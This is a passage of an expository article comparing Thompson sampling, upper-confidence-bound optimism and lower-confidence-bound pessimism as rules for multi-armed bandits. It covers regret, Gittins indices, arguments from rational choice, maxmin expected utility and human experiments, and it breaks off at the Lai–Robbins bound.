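# Probability matching, optimism and pessimism as rules for sequential decisions under uncertainty

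## What do probability matching, optimism and pessimism each tell a decision-maker to do?

Probability matching, optimism and pessimism are three rules for making a series of choices without knowing which option is best. Probability matching, better known as Thompson sampling, means choosing each option with a probability equal to the probability you assign to its being best. An optimist assumes every option is as good as the evidence allows, and a pessimist assumes every option is as bad as it allows. The rules belong to the theory of sequential decisions, developed since the Second World War by statisticians, economists, engineers and computer scientists, and are used in areas including clinical trials, advertising and recommender systems.

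### The bandit problem

The simplest place to compare the rules is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler plays a machine with several levers, or arms, each of which pays a random reward when pulled. The average payout differs from arm to arm. The gambler doesn't know the averages and sees only the reward of the arm they pulled. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) considered clinical trials a worthier setting, where each arm is a treatment of unknown efficacy and each pull gives a treatment to one patient.

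The arithmetic is simplest when every pull ends in a success (reward 1) or a failure (reward 0). Arm $a$ then has a fixed success probability $\theta_a$, unknown to the player, who wants as many successes as possible over $T$ rounds. Playing the arm with the best record so far (exploiting) brings in successes now. Playing an arm with a short record (exploring) may reveal a better one, and the player can use that knowledge in every later round. These two aims often conflict because the arm worth learning about is not the one with the best record.

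### Beliefs and bounds

A prior is the player's probability distribution over the unknown $\theta$ before any data arrive, and the posterior is the distribution Bayes' rule gives after the data. For arms that succeed or fail, a convenient prior is the Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

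Updating a Beta distribution is just counting. A success multiplies the density by $\theta$ and a failure multiplies it by $1-\theta$, so, as Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, set out, a success adds 1 to the $\alpha$ of the arm the player pulled, a failure adds 1 to its $\beta$, and the other arms stay as they were. The posterior mean and standard deviation are

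$$m=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}}.$$

The standard deviation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of plays. An upper confidence bound is then $m+ks$ and a lower confidence bound is $m-ks$, where $k$ sets how much of the plausible range the bounds take in. (Strictly, a Bayesian would call these credible bounds. A confidence bound in the classical sense uses no prior, and the best-known version of optimism rests on one of those.)

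### Regret

Regret measures what it costs not to know the best arm from the start. Write $\theta^*$ for the highest success probability and $A_t$ for the arm played in round $t$. Then

$$\text{Regret}(T,\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\theta^{*}-\theta_{A_t}\mid\theta\right].$$

If the arms succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a player who spends ten rounds on each has a regret of 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 successes. The formula compares success probabilities, so lucky and unlucky payouts don't directly affect regret.

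This is frequentist regret: the world $\theta$ stays fixed, and the expectation covers only the randomness of the rewards and of the player's own choices. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, work mainly with Bayesian regret, the average over the worlds that the prior allows:

$$\text{BayesRegret}(T)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\text{prior}}\left[\text{Regret}(T,\theta)\right].$$

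Regret can be very high in a few possible worlds even when the average is low, but a low average limits how probable those worlds are. Regret is never negative, so if the Bayesian regret is 10, the probability under the prior of a world where regret reaches 100 is at most one in ten.

### The rules as algorithms

All three rules fit the same loop, and so does the greedy choice, the usual baseline. In every round the player

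1. gives each arm a score,
2. plays the arm with the highest score,
3. sees the reward and updates that arm's posterior.

Only the score differs:

- Greedy choice: the posterior mean, $m_a$.
- Optimism, or UCB (for "upper confidence bound"): $m_a+ks_a$.
- Pessimism, or LCB (for "lower confidence bound"): $m_a-ks_a$.
- Thompson sampling: a random draw $\tilde\theta_a$ from the arm's posterior, fresh in every round.

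Suppose a player starts from uniform priors and has three arms with very uneven records. The bounds lie two standard deviations on either side of the mean ($k=2$).

| Arm | Successes | Posterior | Mean | Lower bound | Upper bound | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | Beta(61, 41) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 20% |
| B | 7 of 10 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 57% |
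| C | 1 of 2 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 23% |

A greedy player picks B, which has the highest mean. An optimist picks C because almost nothing is known about it, so it could still be excellent. A pessimist picks A because it is very unlikely to be worse than a coin flip. A player using Thompson sampling might draw 0.58 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.71 for C, and would then play C because it has the highest draw. Over many draws from the same posteriors, they would play A about 20 per cent of the time, B about 57 per cent and C about 23 per cent.

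How much the players disagree depends on $k$. The optimist prefers C to B only when $k$ is above about 1.8, and the pessimist prefers A to B only when $k$ is above about 0.83. When $k=0$, both are greedy. Optimism is therefore a family of rules, and someone has to choose the value of $k$.

If the optimist plays C once and succeeds, Beta(2, 2) becomes Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.60 and an upper bound of 1.00, and the optimist plays C again. If the play fails, Beta(2, 2) becomes Beta(2, 3), with a mean of 0.40 and an upper bound of 0.80. That is below B's 0.93, so the optimist switches to B. One failure is enough to cause the switch because C's high upper bound came almost entirely from how little was known about C.

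The greedy player is slower to switch. It takes two failures in a row at B, which lower B's mean from 0.67 to 0.62 and then to 0.57, before A looks better. The pessimist almost never switches, because A would have to fail 22 times in a row before its lower bound dropped below B's. Ordinary results from A narrow its range and tend to raise the lower bound. In repeated play, pessimism therefore comes close to committing to whichever arm already has a long and decent record.

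The choices converge as every arm gets more data. Suppose each arm has ten times the plays at the same success rate, so that A has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 plays, B in 70 of 100 and C in 10 of 20. B now has the highest mean (0.70), upper bound (0.79) and lower bound (0.61), so the greedy player, the optimist and the pessimist all choose it. Thompson sampling chooses B in more than nine rounds out of ten.

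That agreement requires data on every arm, and a player's own choices determine which arms get data. Russo and colleagues simulated a greedy player 10,000 times, for 1,000 rounds each, on arms with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Sometimes the player starts with the worst arm and happens to succeed twice. With more data, the estimate for that arm settles near 0.7, which is accurate. The untried arms still have posterior means of 0.5, so the player has no reason to switch. In the same simulations, a player using Thompson sampling was almost always choosing the best arm by the last round.

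### Why one draw is enough

Thompson sampling plays each arm with the probability that it is the best. Equivalently, it draws one possible world from the posterior and plays the arm that would be best in that world.

To see this, imagine a hundred equally probable worlds, each a full set of success probabilities for A, B and C. B is the best arm in 57 of them, C in 23 and A in 20. A player who picks one of these worlds at random and plays its best arm will play B 57 per cent of the time, simply because 57 of the worlds have B on top. In general, given the record so far, the true world and the drawn world have the same distribution, so "B is best" has the same probability in both. Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, write the probability of playing arm $a$ given data $D$ as an integral, which for these arms is

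$$\int \mathbf{1}\left[\theta_a=\max_b\theta_b\right]\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The player never has to work the integral out. One draw of $\theta$ per round produces choices with exactly these probabilities, which is why the rule is cheap to run whenever drawing from the posterior is easy.

Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading. The player draws a plausible success *probability* for each arm, not a plausible outcome of the next pull. The difference matters most when the player already knows a lot. Take two arms whose success probabilities are known to be 0.6 and 0.4. A player who drew imaginary outcomes, and settled ties with a coin, would play the worse arm 40 per cent of the time forever. Under Thompson sampling the worse arm's probability of being best is zero, and the player leaves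 it alone. (Psychologists also use "probability matching" for guessing red 60 per cent of the time because red comes up 60 per cent of the time. That is a different habit.)

Matching makes an immediate mistake more likely than playing the arm with the highest probability of being best. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, count a mistake whenever the player picks an arm other than the best one. If arm $a$ is best with probability $q_a$, then playing $a$ is a mistake with probability $1-q_a$, while Thompson sampling makes a mistake with probability $1-\sum_a q_a^2$. In the three-arm example, that is 43 per cent for playing B outright and nearly 60 per cent for Thompson sampling, but Thompson sampling also gives the player information about A and C by sometimes playing them. Sellke and Valiant proved that when the arms are independent under the prior,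 the expected number of mistakes over any horizon is at most twice what the best possible policy would make.

Thompson sampling also directs its extra plays to arms that could plausibly be the best. A cruder rule, "epsilon-greedy", makes the greedy choice in most rounds and picks an arm uniformly at random in a small fraction $\epsilon$ of them. Russo and colleagues compare the two on arms with 600 successes in 1,000 plays, 400 in 1,000, and 2 in 5. The second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third could be better than either. Epsilon-greedy explores the second and third arms equally often, whereas Thompson sampling gives the three arms about 82, 0 and 18 per cent of the plays.

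### Where the rules came from

William R. Thompson proposed probability matching, also called Thompson sampling, in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments. Researchers largely ignored it for decades, though several reinvented it independently. Chapelle and Li helped to revive it in 2011 with experiments at Yahoo. One experiment used real advertisements and page visits, but simulated the clicks with a model. Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.8 per cent, against 4.1 for the best-tuned form of optimism they tried, 5.0 for the greedy choice and 32 for choosing at random.

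Optimism grew out of the theory of regret. In an early procedure for two arms, Herbert Robbins had the player choose greedily except in certain rounds, fixed in advance and increasingly rare, when the player tried one arm or the other regardless of the results so far. Lai and Robbins used upper confidence bounds to let the data set that schedule. In their 1985 rule, which differs slightly from the modern one, the player first identifies a leader, the arm with the highest estimated mean among those with a reasonable share of the plays so far. The arms then take turns as challenger. The player tries the challenger if its upper bound reaches the leader's estimated *mean*, and otherwise plays the leader. In *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (1987), Lai offered a simpler class of rules based on upper confidence bounds and proved them optimal in the long run from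 both the Bayesian and the frequentist point of view.

The bounds were still awkward to compute. Rajeev Agrawal found easier ones in 1995, and Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, adapted them into a rule called UCB1. After trying every arm once, the player chooses the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

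where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward, $n_a$ the number of times the player has pulled it, and $t$ the number of pulls on all arms together. There is no prior. The width comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, which says that the average of $n$ rewards between 0 and 1 falls short of the true mean by $c$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nc^2}$. Putting $c=\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ makes that probability $t^{-4}$, so the upper bound rarely falls below the truth, and more rarely still as play goes on.

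In the three-arm example, after 112 pulls, the UCB1 scores are 0.91 for A, 1.67 for B and 2.67 for C. The scores for B and C exceed 1, the highest possible success probability, because the bound is very loose for arms with few pulls. Only the ranking matters, and C comes first again. The logarithm makes a neglected arm's bonus grow slowly, so, as Russo and Van Roy note, the player never rules an arm out for good because of an unlucky start.

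Pessimism came to bandits from a different problem, in which the player must pick an arm using only a fixed record of past choices. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), by Rashidinejad and colleagues, recommends the arm with the highest value of $\hat r(a)-b(a)$, where $\hat r(a)$ is the arm's average reward in the record and $b(a)$ is a penalty that shrinks as the arm's number of plays grows. This is UCB1's formula with the uncertainty term subtracted instead of added. *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (2023) explains that records are noisy and often lopsided, so an arm tried only twice can easily have the highest raw average by luck. It also applies the idea to players who *can* experiment, using lower bounds to decide which arm to name as the best.

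*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the two principles as opposites, since optimism draws the player away from the existing data and pessimism keeps the player close to it. By the time of *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph on the theory of learning by trial and error, it had become standard to use optimism when players can still gather data and pessimism when they can't.

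## Can any of the three rules be defended as rational choice?

The oldest objection to probability matching comes from a task simpler than a bandit. A light flashes red 60 per cent of the time and green 40 per cent, with no pattern, and a person has to guess the next colour. Someone who guesses red 60 per cent of the time is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while someone who always guesses red is right with probability 0.60. Many people match anyway, and so appear to give up correct guesses.

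The charge is sound for guessing, because the guesser sees the colour whatever they guess. They learn the same thing from any guess, so all that matters is whether the current one is correct. In a bandit, what the player learns depends on which arm they play, so the arm with the lower mean can be the better choice.

Even with only two rounds, starting with the arm that has the lower expected success rate can bring more successes on average. Suppose one arm succeeds with a known probability of 0.55, and the other is untried, with a uniform prior and so a mean of 0.50. Playing the known arm twice brings 1.10 successes on average. The player can instead try the new arm first, stay with it if it succeeds, and otherwise switch to the known arm. The first play succeeds with probability 0.50, and a success raises the new arm's posterior mean to 2/3. This plan brings 0.50 + ½ × 0.67 + ½ × 0.55, or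 about 1.108, successes on average.

This justifies exploring, but not choosing at random. The expected value of a random choice is an average of the values of the arms it might select, and an average can't exceed its largest term. A player who maximises expected reward therefore never gains by randomising, and for that player Thompson sampling can only approximate the best strategy.

### The best possible policy

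The alternative is the Bayes-optimal policy, the plan with the highest expected reward under the player's prior. To find it, the player treats their own beliefs as a state that changes with every result, and works backwards from the last round, as in the example above. This is easy in principle but quickly becomes impractical as arms are added, because $n$ arms that can each be in $m$ states of belief can together be in $m^n$ states.

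John Gittins and David Jones found a way round this in 1974, for players who discount the future. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a reward $t$ rounds away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the whole experiment ends after any given round, so a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to ten rounds on average. The solution gives each arm a score, now called the Gittins index, which Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, writes as

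$$G=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward from playing this arm alone, and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop playing it, which may depend on the results so far. The index is the highest reward per discounted round that the player can get from the arm when free to stop at any time. Always playing the arm with the highest index is optimal. Each index depends on only one arm, so a player with ten arms can solve ten small problems instead of one enormous one. Peter Whittle, who later gave his own proof, recalled an eminent colleague who thought the bandit problem could not be solved.

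In his proof, Weber imagines a casino that charges for every play. An arm's index is the highest charge at which a gambler would start playing it. Whenever bad results make an arm no longer worth its charge, the casino lowers the charge just enough to keep the gambler playing. No policy can then earn more on average than it pays in charges. An arm's charge never rises, and its path depends only on that arm's results, not on when the gambler plays it. A gambler who always plays the arm with the highest charge pays the large charges early, when discounting reduces them least. This gambler also breaks even on average, so no other policy can earn more.

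The index also equals the success probability at which the player would be indifferent between starting with this arm and starting with one whose success probability they already know. For an untried arm with a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.9, Weber's table gives an index of 0.703, which agrees with Katehakis and Derman's calculation. The optimal player would therefore start with the untried arm rather than one known to succeed 70 per cent of the time, even though the untried arm's mean is only 0.50.

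The optimal policy therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty, as optimism does. In Weber's table, an arm with one success in three plays has a slightly higher index than one with five in eleven (0.5163 against 0.5156), although its posterior mean is lower (0.40 against 0.46). But the bonus is smaller than the optimist's in the earlier three-arm example. At a discount factor of 0.9, arm B (7 successes in 10) has an index of 0.72 and arm C (1 in 2) has 0.63, while arm A's index is barely above its mean of 0.60. The optimal policy chooses B, as the greedy player did, whereas the optimist, with $k=2$, chose C. To match the table, $k$ would have to be about 0.4 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.7 for an untried arm, so no single $k$ reproduces the optimal policy.

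Patience brings the two closer. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, report a result of Frank Kelly's: as the discount factor approaches 1, the optimal policy for arms that succeed or fail tends towards playing the arm with the fewest failures. That is C, the optimist's choice. For arms with normally distributed rewards and beliefs, Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proved that

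$$G=m+\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)\,s+o(1)\quad\text{as }\gamma\to1,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the posterior mean and standard deviation, $\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\gamma$, and $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes in the limit. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bonus is about 2.3 standard deviations. A patient player can test an arm thoroughly at little cost relative to the rewards ahead, so even a small chance that it is excellent makes the test worthwhile.

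This is the best argument for optimism as rational choice, but it is only a partial one. Russo stresses that the match holds only in the limit. The Gittins index depends on how noisy the rewards are and how much time the player has to learn from them, while a typical upper confidence bound doesn't. An optimist can therefore spend many rounds on an arm whose rewards are so noisy that the player would learn its value too late to use it.

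Chakravorty and Mahajan note that the benchmark itself, the Gittins policy, eventually plays one arm forever and that this may not be the best arm. For example, if a player has an arm known to succeed 72 per cent of the time and an untried arm with an index of 0.703, the optimal player never tries the new arm, even though it has a 28 per cent chance of being better. This is no defect for someone who discounts at 0.9, since further tests would be expected to lose more reward than they gained. Someone who cares equally about every round out to a distant horizon would object, because a permanent mistake makes regret grow in proportion to time. *Optimistic Gittins Indices* (Gutin and Farias, 2016) addresses the problem by raising the discount factor as play goes on. So whether optimism or Thompson sampling falls short of "the" rational policy depends on how the player values the future, which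 the theory of Bayesian choice does not prescribe.

### At most twice as many mistakes

Thompson sampling has no comparable formula linking it to the Gittins index, but, as already mentioned, its expected number of mistakes is at most twice the lowest possible. Guha and Munagala (2014), in *Stochastic Regret Minimization via Thompson Sampling*, conjectured this bound and proved it for two arms, and for problems in which a single play reveals everything about an arm. In July 2026 Sellke and Valiant settled the conjecture for any number of independent arms, with a proof found by an early version of GPT-5.6. Their result also covers discounting and any other scheme in which later mistakes count no more than earlier ones.

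The proof compares what happens in one round. Let $q_i$ be the probability that arm $i$ is best. Write $L_n$ for the lowest possible expected number of mistakes in $n$ rounds, and $L_n^{(i)}$ for the same number when the player first gets a free look at arm $i$'s next result. Write $T_n$ and $T_n^{(i)}$ for the corresponding numbers under Thompson sampling. Since a player using Thompson sampling plays arm $i$ with probability $q_i$,

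$$T_{n+1}=\Big(1-\sum_i q_i^2\Big)+\sum_i q_i\,T_n^{(i)}.$$

Sellke and Valiant's one-step inequality is a matching lower bound for the optimal policy, with half the first term:

$$L_{n+1}\ge\frac12\Big(1-\sum_i q_i^2\Big)+\sum_i q_i\,L_n^{(i)}.$$

Doubling the second line and subtracting the first cancels the immediate mistakes and shows that $2L_{n+1}-T_{n+1}$ is at least a weighted average of the differences $2L_n^{(i)}-T_n^{(i)}$. With no rounds left, every such difference is zero. By induction, none is ever negative, which proves the theorem.

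The inequality is the hard part. An imitator who has $n$ rounds and has already seen one result from arm $i$ can copy any player who has $n+1$ rounds. When the player first plays arm $i$, the imitator uses the result already seen instead of making a play. If the player never plays arm $i$, the imitator runs out of rounds one play early. Either way, the imitator makes all but one of the player's plays, and makes one fewer mistake if the omitted play was a mistake. Suppose Thompson sampling chooses which arm the imitator sees in advance. The inequality then follows if the omitted play is a mistake at least half as often as Thompson sampling makes one.

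To show this, Sellke and Valiant draw two independent worlds from the posterior. The player acts in the first world and gets the free look at whichever arm is best in the second. Thompson sampling makes a mistake exactly when the two worlds have different best arms. By symmetry, in half of those cases the second world's best arm is the better of the two.

In a case where the missing play was not a mistake, the player never played the second world's best arm, since that play would then have been the missing one and would have been wrong in the first world. If we swap every arm the player never played between the two worlds, the player sees the same results and makes the same moves. Because the arms are independent, the swapped pair of worlds is as probable as the original pair. But the first world's best arm is now one the player never played, so the missing play has become a mistake. Every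 case without a mistake therefore has its own equally probable partner with one, so the missing play is a mistake at least half the time, as required.

The factor of 2 is the best possible, as an example with a single round shows. Suppose one arm is best with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other with probability $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. Playing the first arm is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, while Thompson sampling is wrong with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is nearly twice as large. The ratio is smaller when the probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, where Thompson sampling is wrong 48 per cent of the time and playing the likelier arm is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

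The theorem does not limit how much more reward Thompson sampling can lose, though, because it counts all mistakes equally. Choosing an arm that succeeds 59 per cent of the time over one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time counts as one mistake, and so does choosing an arm that never succeeds. Suppose an untried arm has a 1 per cent chance of yielding 0.01 more reward than a safe arm and a 99 per cent chance of yielding 1 less. In a single round, Thompson sampling makes about twice as many mistakes on average as always choosing the safe arm, but it loses about a hundred times as much reward.

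The swap also fails if playing one arm reveals something about another. For example, one arm might never be the best, but its result might reveal which arm is. A sensible player would play that arm first, accepting one mistake, and then play the best arm every time, whereas a player using Thompson sampling would never play it.

### Other defences of Thompson sampling

If a maximiser of expected reward has no reason to randomise, perhaps Thompson sampling is the right answer to a different question. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun made a proposal of this kind in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2010). Suppose a designer knows the ideal policy for each possible world but not which world is the real one. The designer looks for a single policy whose behaviour is as close as possible, on average, to the ideal policy of the true world, and measures the distance by relative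 entropy, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. In a one-round bandit, the ideal policy for a world where arm $a$ is best is to play $a$. If the designer's policy plays it with probability $p_a$, the distance is $\ln(1/p_a)$, and the average

$$\sum_a q_a\ln\frac{1}{p_a}$$

is smallest when $p_a=q_a$. That is probability matching.

Over many rounds, a player who treated their own choices as evidence would become more confident that B is best simply by playing it, because an ideal player in a world where B is best would play B. Ortega and Braun avoid this by treating actions as interventions, which the player sets from outside, so only the results count as evidence. Under their Bayesian control rule, the player draws a world from the posterior, follows the ideal policy for that world, and updates on what happens.

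Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, reaches the same formula by maximising the geometric average of the probability of choosing the best arm, $\prod_a p_a^{q_a}$. The ordinary average, $\sum_a q_ap_a$, is highest when the player always picks the arm most likely to be best. If two arms have 60% and 40% chances of being best, the geometric average is $p^{0.6}(1-p)^{0.4}$, which peaks at $p=0.6$ and falls to zero if the player always picks the favourite. The logarithm of this product is Ortega and Braun's sum with the sign reversed, so in the one-round case both defences rest on the same assumption, that giving no chance at all to an action that might be best is infinitely bad. A player who only wants reward this round has no reason to accept that assumption.

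Garrabrant's case for it rests on learning. Imagine a false theory that predicts everything correctly, except that it also says a certain harmless action will get you eaten by wolves. Someone who believes the theory strongly enough and maximises expected reward round by round never takes the action, and so never finds out. Random exploration at a steadily falling rate may not help either. If the theory predicts wolves only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the player explores on day $n$ with probability $1/n$, they will explore on only about two of those days in all of time. Under Thompson sampling the player keeps testing the theory on exactly the days when it disagrees with its rivals. As long as the true theory has positive prior probability and the best action is better by a clear margin, the probability of choosing that action tends to 1. (All this assumes that the player can survive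 being wrong about the wolves.)

A commenter on Garrabrant's post objected with the example of a suitcase that has a six-digit lock. In every round, guessing the combination pays 10 if right and 1 if wrong, and passing pays 9. A guess pays barely more than 1 on average, so a player with no interest in future rounds should pass. But Thompson sampling guesses every time, because in every possible world some combination pays 10, which beats passing. It would pass if the model treated the combination as chance within a single theory instead of as a million separate theories. This is a serious difficulty for any defence of Thompson sampling as a principle of rationality, because the rule doesn't specify what counts as a single theory.

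The most detailed recent account keeps closer to ordinary optimisation. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, ask the player to minimise the sum of *squared* expected regrets, round by round, over an unlimited future. If that sum is $S$, ordinary regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{ST}$, so a policy that keeps $S$ small does well at every horizon. Squaring also changes the case against randomising, because the player's objective is no longer a plain average over the arms. With two arms, they prove that Thompson sampling picks the expected next reward $x$ that minimises

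$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta_1,\theta_2)]-x\big)^2+\nu x,\qquad \nu=\mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_1-\theta_2,\ \mathrm{sign}(\theta_1-\theta_2)\big).$$

The first term alone would make the player greedy. The second penalises greed in proportion to $\nu$, which measures how much the player can still learn about which arm is better and is zero once the player is certain. Multiplying $\nu$ by any constant other than 1 would, under some prior, make the player commit to one arm while the other might still be better.

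Thompson sampling isn't optimal by this standard either. Qu and colleagues consider one arm with a known mean and another with a normal posterior. The optimal player always tries the uncertain arm if its mean is no more than 0.276 standard deviations below the known one. At that threshold, Thompson sampling would try it only 39 per cent of the time. When the means are equal, trying the uncertain arm sacrifices no expected reward, yet Thompson sampling still plays the known arm half the time. In a simulation with two arms that succeed or fail, an approximately optimal policy had over 30 per cent less cumulative regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. The account explains well why Thompson sampling works, but it also leads to better policies.

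### Pessimism and several priors

In every argument so far, the player has had a single prior. The standard defence of pessimism starts from the claim that they don't. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, a ball is drawn from an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the reverse.

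Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), gave such people a consistent rule. The player has a set $\mathcal{C}$ of priors and chooses the option $f$ with the highest value of

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)],$$

where $u$ is utility. If $\mathcal{C}$ allows any mixture of black and yellow, red is worth 1/3 and black is worth 0, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3. That matches what people choose. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms. The main change from the usual ones is a weaker form of independence: mixing two options with the same third option has to preserve their ranking only when the third is a sure thing. They also require that a player who is indifferent between two options never objects to hedging between them.

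Whether a pessimistic player experiments depends on whether they apply the rule to whole plans or to single rounds. In the earlier example, the player chose between an arm with a known success probability of 0.55 and an untried arm with a uniform prior. If we add a second, more pessimistic prior for the untried arm, Beta(1, 2) with a mean of 1/3, then under that prior any two-round plan that starts with the untried arm is worth at most 0.88, against 1.10 for staying with the known arm. The maximin player therefore doesn't experiment, though the player with only the uniform prior did. With enough rounds ahead, the maximin player does experiment, because even the more pessimistic prior leaves some chance that the untried arm is excellent, and a plan can exploit that. A player who compares lower confidence bounds in every round would never try the arm, however long the horizon. Gilboa and Schmeidler's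 axioms therefore support a form of pessimism that allows more experimentation than the LCB rule.

But if the set includes a prior under which the untried arm is certainly worse than the known one, a pessimist will never try the untried arm, however long the horizon. Any plan that tries it has a lower worst-case value than always choosing the known arm, and always choosing the known arm never produces the evidence that might rule out that prior.

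Maximin can also lead to inconsistent choices when a player learns something new. Suppose a player in Ellsberg's example has bet on "black or yellow", and then hears that the ball isn't yellow. After updating every prior in the set, red is worth at least 1/3 and black possibly nothing, so the player would like to switch to red. But a plan to win on yellow and switch to red otherwise is the same as betting on "red or yellow", which the player originally ranked lower. Such a player might pay not to hear the news. Maximin alone therefore doesn't guarantee consistency when choices come in sequence, though theorists can restore it by restricting the set of priors or making the player commit to a plan in advance.

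Leonid Hurwicz had suggested a compromise in 1951: give the worst case a weight of $\alpha$ and the best case a weight of $1-\alpha$. Applied to bounds at $m\pm ks$, this gives

$$\alpha(m-ks)+(1-\alpha)(m+ks)=m+(1-2\alpha)ks,$$

so optimism, greed and pessimism become points on one scale, at $\alpha=0$, ½ and 1. In the three-arm example, the player picks C when $\alpha$ is below about 0.05, A when it is above about 0.71, and B in between. Hurwicz's formula leaves $\alpha$ to temperament, and it makes no allowance for the number of rounds left, which was what justified the optimist's bonus in the first place.

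### What people do

People in bandit experiments don't follow any one of the rules exactly. According to *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, early studies suggested that people choose options in proportion to their expected values, while later ones found that people also use uncertainty to decide what to explore.

Samuel Gershman designed a test in 2018 to separate the ways in which uncertainty might matter. In the dataset that *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters underlying human choice behavior* analyses again, 44 people chose repeatedly between two arms. Gershman modelled the probability of choosing the left arm as

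$$\Phi\left(w_1\frac{m_L-m_R}{\sqrt{s_L^2+s_R^2}}+w_2(s_L-s_R)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$, this is exactly Thompson sampling for normal beliefs. More uncertainty about either arm makes the choice more random. A positive $w_2$ adds an optimist's bonus, which pulls the player towards whichever arm is less certain. Gershman found evidence of both effects: people favoured the more uncertain arm, and also chose more randomly when their total uncertainty was higher.

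People also seem to use methods that need less computation. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* reports that its subjects combined these strategies with occasional choices that ignored value and with a bonus for options they had never seen. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* uses Thompson sampling with both additions, the model that had best predicted held-out choices in an earlier comparison on the same task.

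Some evidence points to pessimism as well. In *Why so gloomy?* (2018), Guo and Yu had 107 students play 200 short games of simulated ice fishing, each with four holes and 15 attempts. Before each set of games, the students saw a report of catches from the same lake. At the end of each game, 32 of them estimated the success rate of any hole they had never tried. Their estimates were significantly too low in three of the four lakes, and hardly differed between lakes where the true average was 0.67 and those where it was 0.33. The students still earned only slightly less than the optimal policy would have.

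Guo and Yu argue that pessimism offsets two other errors. The students' choices fitted a model in which people assume that success rates can change without warning, although the real rates were fixed, and choose somewhat randomly instead of optimally. In simulations of players with both habits, underestimating untried options raised total earnings, probably because it kept the players from leaving a good hole too often. This pessimism is in the players' beliefs, which is different from scoring each option by its lower bound, and it helped only because of the other two habits.

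## How fast does each rule learn when the options are unrelated?

Arms are unrelated when playing one reveals nothing about the others. Theorists know almost exactly how slowly regret can grow in a fixed world with unrelated arms. The slowest possible growth is proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Thompson sampling achieves this rate, and so does optimism if the upper bounds are wide enough. Greed and pessimism don't, because a player who follows either can abandon the best arm and never come back.

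### The Lai–Robbins bound

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved a limit on how well any "consistent" policy can do. A policy is consistent if, in every possible world, its regret eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$. (Without some such condition, a player who always chose the first arm would have no regret in the worlds where that arm was best.) Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, state the limit for arms that succeed or fail. Let $N_a(T)$ be the number of times the player pulls an inferior arm $a$ in $T$ rounds. Then for any $\varepsilon>0$, however small, and for every large enough $T$,

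$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{KL}(\theta_a,\theta^*)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

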